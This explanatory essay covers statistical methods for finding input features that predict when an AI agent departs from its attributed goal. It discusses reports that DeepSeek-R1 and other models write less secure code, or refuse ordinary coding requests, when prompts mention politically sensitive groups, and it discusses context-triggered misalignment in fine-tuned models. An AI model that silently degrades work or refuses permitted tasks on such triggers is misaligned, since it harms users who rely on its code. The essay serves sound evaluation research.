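# Searching input features for hidden structure in AI behavior, and the multiple-comparisons problem

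## What a goal attribution leaves unexplained

A goal attribution is a claim that a system pursues some goal. Researchers now attribute goals to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose one action after another in some environment. Someone might claim that a coding agent is trying to make the tests pass, or that a sales assistant is trying to please the customer. Such claims are useful because people can use them to predict what an agent will do in situations nobody has observed yet. But an agent occasionally does something the goal gives it no reason to do, and people usually treat those cases as noise.

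Deviations from an attributed goal can look random across all inputs yet cluster when an analyst sorts the inputs by the right property, such as the language or length of the request. But there are endless properties to try, and an analyst who tries enough of them will find some that seem to matter only by chance, which statisticians call the multiple-comparisons problem. AI agents also present a more basic problem, because the field has no established method for reliably attributing goals to them, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

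### From a goal to a prediction

Taken alone, the claim that a mouse wants the cheese implies that it heads for the cheese every time, so a single wrong turn would refute it. People who try to make goal attributions precise therefore allow for error.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) works this out for a mouse that starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese to the left or the right with equal probability. The supposed goal gives the mouse +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The paper predicts the mouse's behavior by making the probability of each move proportional to exp(β × the payoff expected from that move), where β is a "rationality parameter". At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the better side. If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β is log 2, because exp(log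 2) = 2 and exp(−log 2) = ½, which gives odds of four to one. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so attributing the goal improves the average by 0.19. For a mouse that always went to the cheese, the improvement would be 0.69.

The formula spreads the 20% of wrong turns evenly over both sides. Suppose instead that the mouse always finds the cheese when it is on the right, but only 60% of the time when it is on the left. Its overall success rate is still 80%, so the best β is still log 2 and the score is still 0.19, because the formula makes the same prediction for both sides and the score depends only on the total number of successes. Anyone who knew the success rate for each side could predict this mouse much better.

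Models that attribute a goal to an agent often also make an assumption about noise in its behavior. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), which infers beliefs, desires and goals from the paths that agents take, assumes that an agent follows a "noisily near-shortest path" to its goal. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) point out that such models of human behavior fail when a person's departures from the best action are consistent over time instead of independent. Their own model predicts whole policies, so a person's early actions in an episode change its predictions for later ones.

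### The residual

The part that the attribution fails to predict has a simple definition when the outcome is yes or no. For an input x, let y be 1 if the system deviates from the goal and 0 if it does not, and let p(x) be the deviation rate that the attribution allows for that input. The residual is

r = y − p(x).

The developers of a fictional assistant say that its goal is to "carry out the user's request as stated". They give it 10,000 prompts, once each, and it deviates on 500. They then pair the goal with a uniform slip rate of 5%, so p(x) = 0.05 for every prompt. Each deviation has a residual of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, and each of the other 9,500 prompts has a residual of 0 − 0.05 = −0.05. The residuals sum to +475 for the deviations and −475 for the rest, so they average zero.

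The average residual is zero because the developers set the predicted rate to the 5% they observed, and any rate chosen that way makes the residuals cancel. The zero is therefore not evidence for the attribution. If they had taken the rate from last month's prompts, an average near zero would at least have meant that they had predicted the total successfully.

The residuals also depend on how the developers worded the goal. If they had written "carry out the request as stated, unless it contains an obvious mistake", some of the 500 deviations would have counted as successes without any change in what the assistant did. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise this problem for goals in general in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A tennis player may aim to win a match, or to win it within a certain margin, and it is hard to say in general how an observer should tell such goals apart.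 They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score for it only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. Even if they are right, residuals are still usable, because they are defined relative to a stated attribution. Once the developers have fixed the goal and p(x), whether the residuals depend on the input is a factual question.

### Slips or a tendency

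The 500 deviations may be slips, meaning that every prompt carried the same 5% risk regardless of its content. Or they may come from a tendency, meaning that something in the input makes the assistant more likely to deviate. The difference matters because users can plan for slips, whereas a tendency may concentrate the deviations in the situations where they do the most harm.

The overall rate is no help in choosing. Let w be the share of prompts that have some property, a the deviation rate on those prompts, and b the rate on the others. All that the developers know is

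w·a + (1 − w)·b = 0.05.

This is one equation with three unknowns. It holds if a and b are both 5%, which is the slip reading. It also holds if the assistant deviates on half of 1,000 prompts and on none of the other 9,000, or if it deviates on 8% of one half of the prompts and 2% of the other. No summary of the residuals can distinguish these cases if it ignores the prompts. In all three cases, the residual is 0.95 for 500 prompts and −0.05 for the other 9,500, so the average, spread and histogram are the same.

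*Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 coin flips, in which the coin landed on the side it started from 178,079 times, or 50.8%. The overall count of heads, 175,421 or 50.0%, looks like pure chance because coins that started heads up landed heads slightly more often, coins that started tails up landed tails slightly more often, and the two effects cancelled in the total.

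AI agents can show something similar. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through text-drawn grids to a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door for it to open, so the key was useless. The agent's moves were optimal 97.2% of the time. An observer with only that number would attribute to the agent the goal of reaching the goal square, treat the other 3% or so of moves as mistakes, and predict nearly every move. Yet 75% of the non-optimal moves went towards the key. This is slightly weaker evidence that the key attracted the agent than it seems, because when the key lies in the opposite direction from the goal, even a careless wrong move is likely to head towards it. A cleaner comparison used grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed a key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs on these grids. It reached the goal in 71.4%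 of them, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key.

Another way to separate slips from a tendency is to give the system the same input many times. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's error into bias, a consistent pull towards a wrong outcome, and variance, inconsistency between attempts. They point out that a model can have a lower overall error rate while a larger share of its error is variance. In most of their experiments, they took at least 30 samples per question. The developers of the fictional assistant could likewise run each of the 500 prompts 30 more times. If the deviations were slips, a prompt should produce one or two more on average, whereas a prompt that reliably causes deviations should produce close to 30. Weak tendencies would be much harder to see, because deviation rates of 8% and 2% mean only 2.4 and 0.6 expected deviations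 in 30 runs. Even a clear result would not show what the prompts that cause deviations have in common.

People disagree about how much such consistency reveals about goals. Hägele and colleagues, several of them at the AI company Anthropic, treat errors dominated by bias as a sign that a system consistently pursues the wrong objective. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, objected that a broken model which gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. The team accepted this, said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name for what they measured, and agreed that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The critic seems right on this point. Consistent errors on an input are good evidence against the slip reading, but they fall short of evidence for a rival goal. *The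 belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists other sources of the same wrong move: the agent may have misread the situation, or may have had the right information and failed to act on it. In three of the paper's grid-world cases, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

The developers might also reasonably accept a 5% slip rate if the simple description serves them well. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, a philosophical essay on whether beliefs are real, considers a similar choice. He scattered random errors over rows of printed dots, ten black and then ten white, and imagines two people who bet on the next dot. Jones uses the plain black-and-white rule and allows for many misses. Brown has noticed some regularity in the misses, so he uses a far more complicated rule and allows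 for only 5%. Brown tells Jones that what Jones calls noise is really pattern. Jones answers that the simple rule is making just as much money for less work. Dennett thinks that both patterns are real, since both beat chance, and that the choice between them depends on how much errors matter and how much calculation is practical. He goes further with people, arguing that two interpreters of the same person may each dismiss different actions as noise, and that there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right. On this view, "carries out requests, with 5% slips" can be a good description of the assistant even if a more detailed one exists. But Brown's rule is justified only if it predicts when the *next* miss will come, and fitting the misses already on the page does not show that it can.

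### Null hypotheses and p-values

Before crediting Brown with a discovery, we would want to know how easily chance could have produced the same regularity. The standard test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that a given feature of the input makes no difference to the residuals. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

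For example, the mathematician John Kerrich flipped a coin 10,000 times and got 5,067 heads, a count that Bartoš and colleagues cite. The null hypothesis is that heads and tails are equally likely. A fair coin would give 5,000 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so Kerrich's result is 67 heads above the expected number. Fair coins land at least that far away, in either direction, in about 18% of such experiments, so the p-value is 0.18 and the result is not unusual. Many fields call a p-value below 0.05 "statistically significant", which here would have required about 100 heads more or fewer than expected.

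If we treat the flips as independent, the same calculation for the larger experiment gives a p-value below one in a billion billion under the null hypothesis that the starting side makes no difference. Kerrich could not have found this effect in his data because he did not record which side the coin started on.

*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) gives the American Statistical Association's position on the most common mistakes in interpreting p-values. A p-value of 0.18 does not mean that the coin has an 18% chance of being fair, because the calculation assumes a fair coin. A tiny p-value does not mean a large effect. The side a coin starts on shifts the odds by less than one percentage point, and it took hundreds of thousands of flips to detect that shift clearly. A large p-value does not prove the null hypothesis. When Arghal and colleagues rotated, mirrored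 and transposed their grids, or swapped start and goal, they found no statistically significant change in the agent's performance. That is some reassurance that the layout did not matter, but there could still be effects too small for the test to detect.

For the fictional assistant, a null hypothesis would be that the residuals do not depend on one particular property of the prompts. The p-value is easiest to interpret when somebody has picked that property in advance. In the coin experiment, for example, the flippers set out to test a physics model's 2007 prediction that coins would land on their starting side about 51% of the time. A developer who reads through 500 deviations looking for anything they might have in common has no such prediction to test, and a property that makes no difference will still give a p-value below 0.05 about one time in twenty.

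## Splitting the residuals by a feature of the input

Suppose the developers of the fictional assistant do pick a property in advance. They suspect that long prompts cause trouble, so they split the 10,000 prompts into those over 500 words and the rest, and check whether the two groups depart from the predicted 5% by different amounts. The property they split by is called a conditioning feature, and the prompts that share it form a slice. Stratified residual analysis means comparing residuals between slices instead of averaging them over all inputs.

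Machine-learning researchers do much the same with ordinary errors. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, a paper about finding the weak spots of classifiers, count a model as degraded on a slice if its average performance there is worse than its average everywhere else by more than a chosen margin. For a goal attribution, the residual takes the place of performance:

D = (average residual inside the slice) − (average residual outside it).

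If the attribution allows the same deviation rate for every prompt, that rate cancels out and D is the difference between the two observed deviation rates. If it allows different rates, D is that difference minus the difference the attribution predicted. For example, if long prompts deviate 14% of the time and p(x) is 0.14 for each of them, their average residual is zero.

### Two features of the prompts

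Feature A is whether the prompt is long. The 1,000 long prompts have 140 deviations, a rate of 14%, and the other 9,000 have 360, a rate of 4%. With a predicted rate of 5%, the average residual is +0.09 for the long prompts and −0.01 for the others, so the difference D is 0.10.

Under the null hypothesis that length makes no difference, both groups share one underlying deviation rate, and the best estimate of it is the overall rate p̄, which is 5%. The two-proportion z-test divides the observed difference by the typical size of the differences that chance alone would produce:

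z = (a − b) / √( p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) )

Here a and b are the deviation rates inside and outside the slice, and n₁ and n₀ are the corresponding numbers of prompts. For feature A the denominator is 0.0073, so z is about 13.8. If the null hypothesis is true, |z| exceeds 1.96 about 5% of the time and practically never gets near 13.8.

Feature B is whether the prompt ends with a question mark. It also covers 1,000 prompts, with 68 deviations (6.8%), compared with 432 (4.8%) among the other 9,000. The difference has a z of about 2.75 and a p-value of about 0.006. Most fields would call this result significant if the developers had planned to test only this feature. If they found it after trying many others, they would have to correct the p-value first.

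The formula works only for reasonably large groups, and it assumes the prompts are independent. If 50 of the long prompts were near-copies and the assistant failed on all of them, the developers would learn little more than they would from one failure, but the formula would count 50 independent failures.

A large z also does not mean that a feature accounts for most of the deviations. For that, the developers can split the variance of the residuals into a part between the slices and a part within them. With w as the share of prompts in the slice,

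p̄(1 − p̄) = w(1 − w)(a − b)² + [ w·a(1 − a) + (1 − w)·b(1 − b) ].

The first term on the right is the between-slice part. For feature A the equation is 0.0475 = 0.0009 + 0.0466, so length accounts for 1.9% of the variance. Feature B accounts for 0.08%. z² equals the number of prompts times the between-slice share. With a million prompts and the same rates, feature B would still account for 0.08% of the variance, but its z would be 27.5.

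The 1.9% makes feature A look less useful than it is. The share stays low because the outcome is yes or no and even the worse slice has a rate of only 14%, so nobody can predict individual deviations well. Long prompts make up a tenth of the prompts but 28% of the deviations. They have about 100 more deviations than they would at the other prompts' rate of 4%, which could be well worth knowing. The remaining 98% of the variance could consist of slips or of tendencies tied to features the developers have not tried, and this split does not show which.

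### Structure that single splits miss

Testing one feature at a time can also miss a strong tendency entirely. Suppose the developers collect another 10,000 prompts, each asking the assistant to work on an attached document. Half of the requests are in French and half in English, and the documents are split the same way, independently of the requests. The assistant deviates 9% of the time when the languages of the request and document differ, and 1% of the time when they match.

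Each of the four combinations has 2,500 prompts, with 225 deviations in each mismatched group and 25 in each matching one. The French requests therefore have 225 + 25 = 250 deviations in 5,000 prompts, or 5%, and so do the English requests. Splitting by the language of the document also gives 5% in both groups, so z is zero in both tests. But if the developers split by whether the languages match, they get 450 deviations in the mismatched prompts and 50 in the matching ones. That gives a z of about 18.4, which is higher than for feature A.

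Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one feature depends on the other. The effects would cancel this exactly only by coincidence, so most interactions probably leave some trace in the splits by a single feature. But the trace can be faint, and searching pairs of features greatly increases the number of tests.

Language and context interact in real models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a safety benchmark in English and Korean, varies both the language and the geopolitical setting of dangerous requests. The setting changed the effect of language in ways that differed substantially between models. Translating the requests alone would not have revealed this.

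### What a split needs

Splitting by a feature can reveal structure only if the feature varies in the data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned on data containing some insecure code. Adding coding-related text, such as a code template, to unrelated questions made misaligned answers more common. A researcher who asked only the plain questions could not have split the results by coding context. Someone must also have recorded the feature. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but often fail when the patient has no chest drain, a device used to treat the condition. Hospital records may not mention the drain, in which case an analyst who relies on them cannot split the cases by it.

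Both sides of the split also need enough cases. If only 50 prompts ended with a question mark, a deviation rate of 6.8% would mean three or four deviations and a rate of 5% would mean two or three, and no test could tell these apart. Even 1,000 prompts are not many for a difference this small. If the true rates were 6.8% and 4.8%, a fresh set of 10,000 prompts would give a p-value below 0.05 only about three times in four.

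The most troublesome requirement is that the feature should not be standing in for another one. The X-ray models had learned to look for the drain because drains and collapsed lungs tend to occur together. The same could be true of feature A if long prompts more often contain contradictory instructions. The 500 deviations could then break down like this:

| | Over 500 words | 500 words or fewer |
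|---|---|---|
| With contradictory instructions | 139 of 900 (15.4%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Without | 1 of 100 (1%) | 160 of 8,000 (2%) |
| All prompts | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 360 of 9,000 (4%) |

In this version, long prompts have a lower deviation rate than short ones in both rows, but more than three times the rate overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because nine in ten long prompts contain a contradiction, compared with one in nine short ones. The overall figures are still correct, and a developer who knows only that a prompt is long should expect a 14% risk. But asking users to write shorter prompts might not help if the contradictions remained. To find out what a feature does by itself, the developers would have to change it and keep everything else the same.

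### Political words and insecure code

The security company CrowdStrike ran an experiment of this kind on DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tests whether the model writes less secure code when the prompt mentions something politically sensitive in China. The null hypothesis was that such a mention makes no difference, as should be the case if the model's goal is simply to write the code the user wants.

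The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They put the sentence "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" before each task, either alone or with a type of organization ("for a financial institution"), a political or geographical phrase ("based in Tibet", "run by the Falun Gong"), or both. They tested 121 such configurations and ran every task five times in each, producing 250 responses per configuration and 30,250 per model. Every configuration used the same tasks, so Simpson's paradox could not arise from more sensitive words appearing more often with harder tasks.

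A second language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human graded 85 of the responses as a check, and the model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Random grading errors would mostly make differences between configurations harder to detect. It would be worse if the political words themselves affected the grades. Those words could well appear in the code being graded, and a check on 85 responses is too small to rule out such an effect.

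With nothing added to the sentence, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained vulnerable code. A Western open-source model had a rate of 16%, according to Lawfare. When the researchers told DeepSeek-R1 that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, its rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this rise of 8.2 percentage points as an increase of almost 50% relative to the baseline. It also reports that several phrases had statistically significant effects, and that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but gives no p-values.

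The Tibet result can be roughly checked with a two-proportion test. In 250 responses, 27.2% is 68 vulnerable ones and 19% is 47 or 48, which gives a z of about 2.2 and a p-value of about 0.03. But that comparison adds both Tibet and the industrial control system to the prompt. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the *Washington Post*'s earlier figure for industrial control systems with no political phrase, which is 22.8%, or 57 responses out of 250. Comparing 68 with 57 gives a z of about 1.1 and a p-value of about 0.26, so on these numbers the effect of the word "Tibet" could easily be chance.

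The example that CrowdStrike chose to highlight is weaker evidence of a political effect than it appears, but this does not refute CrowdStrike's claim. Tibet also appeared in other configurations, and a test that pooled them would have more data. Comparing the results task by task could make the p-value smaller or larger, and would be better than using the simple formula, which ignores that the same 50 tasks recur.

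The same article reports that 42.1% of responses were unsafe when the prompt put the Islamic State in charge of the industrial control system. DeepSeek-R1 refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State, so this percentage probably comes from about 100 answers. The difference from 22.8% still gives a z of about 3.6. But the tasks the model agreed to do may not be typical of all 50. If it tended to refuse the easier ones, the unsafe rate would rise without any change in how it wrote code.

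The refusals are much clearer evidence. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always wrote the code. In some cases DeepSeek-R1 planned a full answer in its reasoning and then replied that it could not help. If we attribute to the model the goal of carrying out coding requests and count refusals as deviations, we hardly need a significance test for this slice.

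CrowdStrike says that it lacks the information to explain the insecure code. It considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code on purpose. Its own suggestion is that training to comply with Chinese rules on political content taught the model to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that this spilled over into its code. The *Washington Post* account lists three possibilities:

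- the model is sabotaging the work under government directives;
- the training data contained worse code from places like Tibet than from the United States;
- the model has inferred by itself that rebellious regions should get flawed code.

A commenter on Slashdot offered a more mundane explanation, that any irrelevant detail may distract the model. CrowdStrike's experiment could help test this because it included nonpolitical phrases, such as mentions of a retail company and a car maker, but the company's report does not give the rates for those phrases.

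In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post, gersonkroiz describes an attempt to repeat the experiment. The team tried two of the political phrases and a control phrase on 20 tasks, with five runs each, and found no noticeable difference. The result was the same with simpler yes-or-no grading, and on a set of 282 samples graded by a conventional code scanner instead of a language model. The post warns that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design and that the team had no background in security.

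These null results are weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, an experiment with 100 responses in each group would reach a p-value below 0.05 less than a third of the time. With 282 in each group, the chance would be a little under two-thirds. The baseline was also much higher, with about 85% of DeepSeek-R1's code counted as vulnerable even without a political phrase, which left little room for it to get worse. A commenter who read some of the responses agreed with the grading, so the two teams may have used tasks of quite different difficulty.

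*What's in America's Code?* (2026), a later study by the consulting firm Booz Allen, tested newer models by comparing code written for a US federal agency with code written for nobody in particular. The vulnerability score of the agency code was 130% higher for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% higher for MiniMax M2.5, 5% higher for DeepSeek V4-Pro, unchanged for Kimi K2.5, and 18% lower for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The study also included neutral phrases, such as a local restaurant, which help to separate the effect of politics from that of distraction. But refusals left only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs with a vulnerability score. Spread evenly over five models and 27 phrases, that is fewer than eight runs for each combination, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

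Booz Allen calls for a ban on Chinese models in US government work, although it says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional. Fox News asked outside experts about the study, and they disagreed. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London thought that there was not enough evidence to verify the causal claims and that the prompts were unnatural. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, found the study credible but suspected that the flaws were a side effect of politically aligned training, and he doubted that the difference was large in practice.

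The evidence for such a split is strongest so far for Qwen3-Coder. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, reports that the model was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app for "a US defense contractor" than for "a Chinese defense contractor". The gap disappeared after Luria's company, Hirundo, altered the model to remove its political alignment, though Hirundo has a commercial interest in this result. The two studies also used different comparisons, so their percentages do not measure the same effect, but in both, mentioning an American customer made the code worse. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have done the opposite in CrowdStrike's experiment, writing its most secure code for American projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. A split found in one Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that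 another model has the same split.

CrowdStrike acknowledges that political biases were somewhat easy to anticipate, and it suspects that other models have their own trigger words. It needed 121 configurations to cover a few dozen phrases that its researchers already had reason to suspect.

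## How many features there are to try

CrowdStrike's researchers could write a short list of phrases because they already suspected political words. Developers with no such suspicion have to decide how widely to search. Suppose the developers of the fictional assistant list 30 properties that a prompt either has or lacks, such as being over 500 words long, ending with a question mark or containing code. They also want to try combinations, because single features can miss a strong tendency, as they did with the mismatch between French and English.

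Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, a program for finding data on which a model performs badly, define a slice as one or more conditions joined by "and", with at most one condition per feature. Each condition here requires a feature to be either present or absent. With up to three features per combination, the count is as follows:

| Features combined | Ways to choose them | Present/absent patterns | Slices |
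|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Two | 435 | 4 | 1,740 |
| Three | 4,060 | 8 | 32,480 |
| Total | | | 34,280 |

If a slice can use any number of features, it can require, exclude or ignore each one. Leaving out the slice that ignores every feature, 30 features give 3^30 − 1 possible slices, or about 2 × 10^14.

Nearly all of these slices are empty. Each of the 10,000 prompts belongs to about a billion slices, so the average slice contains 0.05 prompts. The developers can skip any slice that is too small to test, and search algorithms rely heavily on this. Sagadeeva and Boehm ran their program on 192 million rows of advertising data, where only 209 of 75,573,541 yes/no features applied to enough rows to test. Even so, 13,248 combinations of six features applied to enough rows.

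### Features in ordinary language

The 30 features are a choice, and someone could always add others, such as "sounds impatient" or "asks for something the user could have looked up". The feature that matters may be one that nobody thinks of. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a language model that answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language. A feature for the language of the prompt would not have separated these cases from other English prompts. Another model had memorized the wrong answer to a particular problem and kept giving it even though its own reasoning had reached the right one, and nothing in the wording of the problem would reveal this.

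Language models can suggest features, but their suggestions may be far from complete. *HypoSpace* (2025) tests models on problems for which all the valid hypotheses can be listed. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest models of that year, covered only 60–70% of them. The models' main weakness was repeating themselves. Newer models may well do better, but there is no complete list of the features of ordinary language to check their suggestions against.

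Developers can still get a count by restricting the form of a feature. If it must be a ten-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^40 candidates, most of them nonsense. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for finding the failures of image-recognition models, has a language model write hypotheses from pairs of an attribute and a value, such as "occlusion: by car". Each phrase must also pick out a definite set of inputs, so the developers would have to settle who or what decides whether a prompt "sounds impatient" before they look at the deviations.

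### The feature that always fits

A search with no restrictions on the features will always find one that matches the deviations perfectly. Consider the feature "is one of the 500 prompts on which the assistant deviated". The deviation rate is 100% inside this slice and 0% outside it, so the difference D is 1, z is 100, and the feature accounts for all of the variance. But such a feature would exist even if the developers had picked the deviations by rolling a 20-sided die for each prompt. It is also useless for prompts beyond the original 10,000. None of them is on the list, so anyone who relied on the feature would predict that the assistant will never deviate on them.

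*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) is about checking whether algorithms treat groups of people equally. Kearns and colleagues point out that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified, which they call a form of overfitting. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues imagine an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then points to a group that did better than predicted. The algorithm may have underestimated the group, or its members may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require accurate predictions only for groups from a class of limited complexity, such as groups defined by combinations of four attributes.

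Without such a limit, more prompts would not solve the problem. Suppose that in one world the assistant has a 5% chance of deviating each time it answers any prompt. In another, somebody has secretly picked 5% of all possible prompts at random, and the assistant always deviates on exactly those. As long as no prompt occurs twice, the two worlds produce the same kind of data, and no analysis can tell them apart. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) uses an argument of this kind to prove that some checks on predictions need exponentially many samples.

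A restriction also has to cover the ways of combining features. Suppose that each of the 30 features is present in about 17% of prompts, independently of the others, and that none of them affects the 5% risk. The 4,060 slices that require three features to be present then contain about 50 prompts each. Most have only a few deviations, but around 15 have eight or more by chance. A developer could join the 20 worst slices with "or", selecting prompts that are long, polite and contain code, or that mention a date, a price and a city, and so on. The combined group would cover close to 1,000 prompts and have a deviation rate of about 16%. That is higher than the 14% for feature A, the length of the prompt, even though the group's high rate is due entirely to chance. There are about 10^72 ways to choose 20 slices from the 34,280, so some combinations can be expected to have high deviation rates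 by chance.

A feature with an awkward definition can still capture something real. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) describes *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued the company. The evidence showed no discrimination against women in general, but the company's seniority system did discriminate against Black women hired after 1970. The court refused to let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, and the judge worried that protected classes would proliferate. The judge was right that combinations multiply quickly, but this one described a real harm.

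How natural a feature sounds also depends on the vocabulary. "A French request with an English document, or an English request with a French document" sounds pieced together, while "the languages differ" sounds simple, but both describe the same slice of the developers' prompts. *ProbeLLM* (2026) defines a failure mode of a language model as a "structured subset" of its failures on which the model fails consistently. Every subset of the failures has a failure rate of 100%, so only the requirement of structure can rule a subset out. The developers therefore need to decide what counts as structure before they see the deviations, because afterward they can always find a vocabulary in which their best result looks simple.

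### The price in data

Once the developers have fixed the list, they can calculate how much its length widens the margin of error. Hoeffding's inequality covers a single slice chosen in advance. If the slice contains n independent prompts, the probability that its observed deviation rate differs from the true rate by at least t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). For 1,000 prompts, this bound falls to 5% at t = 0.043, so the 95% margin is 4.3 percentage points.

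To cover M slices at once, the developers can use the union bound: the probability that at least one of several things happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. If each slice has at most a 0.05/M chance of exceeding its margin, the chance that any of them does is at most 5%. Solving for the margin gives

t = √( ln(2M / 0.05) / 2n ).

The number of slices appears only inside a logarithm, and the formula then takes the square root, so the margin grows very slowly:

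| What the developers allow | Number of slices | Margin for a slice of 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One slice, chosen in advance | 1 | 4.3 points |
| Up to three of the 30 features | 34,280 | 8.4 points |
| Any number of the 30 features | 2 × 10^14 | 13.5 points |
| Any ten-word phrase | 10^40 | 22 points |
| Any patchwork of 20 slices | 10^72 | 29 points |
| Any subset of the 10,000 prompts | 2^10,000 | 186 points |

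Going from one slice to 34,280 less than doubles the margin. With no restriction, the margin exceeds 100 points, so the bound is useless.

Feature A's rate of 14% is nine points above the overall 5%, which is enough to stand out even if the developers tested all 34,280 slices. The patchwork's rate is 11 points above the overall rate, which would also be enough if the patchwork were one of those slices. But the developers had to search patchworks to find it, and the margin for that search is 29 points, so 11 is not enough.

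Feature B, the question mark, is only 1.8 points above the overall rate. Its p-value was 0.006, yet it fails even the margin for a single slice. That margin is wide because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true rate, including 50%, where chance variation is largest. For a true rate of 5%, the upper margins are really about 1.4 points for one slice and a little under 4 points for all 34,280, so Feature B passes the first but not the second.

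All these margins assume slices of 1,000 prompts. This is reasonable for combinations of three features if each feature is present in half of the prompts, independently of the others, because each combination then contains about 1,250 prompts. For slices of 50 prompts, the margin for all 34,280 slices is 38 points. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely in their setting, partly because they require slices to be large. This is convincing for the advertising data, where their default minimum of 1% of the rows is 1.9 million rows, which gives a margin of 0.3 points even for 2 × 10^14 slices. But 1% of the developers' prompts is only 100, which gives a margin of 27 points for the 34,280 slices.

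The union bound fails for an infinite list of features, even if they produce relatively few different slices. "Over t words" is a different feature for every number t, but 10,000 prompts have at most 10,000 different lengths, so these features produce at most 10,001 different slices. Statisticians handle such cases with the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class of features *shatters* a set of prompts if, for every subset, some feature picks out exactly that subset. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter.

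The VC dimension of "over t words" is 1, because no threshold picks out the shorter of two prompts without the longer one. For the 34,280 slices it is at most 15, because shattering 16 prompts would take 65,536 slices, one for each subset. The class of all possible features can shatter any set of prompts, so its VC dimension is infinite, which is why it always contains a perfect but empty feature.

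Kearns and colleagues give a bound of this kind for groups of people. They score a group by its share of the population multiplied by the gap between its rate and the overall rate. Feature A's score is 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009. If the class of groups has VC dimension d and there are m examples, then for a fixed classifier the error in these scores is at most roughly √(d·log(m)/m) for all groups at once. Even a class with infinitely many groups can therefore be manageable if d is small compared with m.

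### The price in computing time

Checking 34,280 slices against 10,000 prompts takes about 340 million look-ups, or a third of a second for a computer that does a billion per second. Checking all 2 × 10^14 slices would take about 65 years. With 60 features instead of 30, the developers would need less than twice as many prompts per slice for the same margin, but checking every slice would take 2 × 10^14 times as long.

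This gap also appears in the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. The amount of data it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, while its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), a more recent method for making accurate predictions for many groups, still has to go through an explicit list of them.

Kearns and colleagues investigate whether a reliable shortcut could exist. They define auditing as finding a group in the class whose score is above some threshold, or reporting that there is none. They prove that auditing is equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*. In this problem, a learner receives examples with yes/no labels and a class of rules for predicting the labels. If some rule in the class does clearly better than guessing, the learner must find a rule that does at least somewhat better than guessing. "Agnostic" means that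 no rule has to be perfect.

The connection is that every slice is also a rule: predict a deviation for prompts inside the slice and none for prompts outside it. Suppose that the assistant deviates on exactly half of all prompts, and that a slice with a share w of the prompts has a deviation rate a. The probability that the rule is right is then

½ + 2w(a − ½).

The rule beats guessing by twice the slice's share times its gap. If a is below ½, the opposite rule has this advantage. So a fast way to find bad slices would also be a fast way to find predictive rules, and vice versa.

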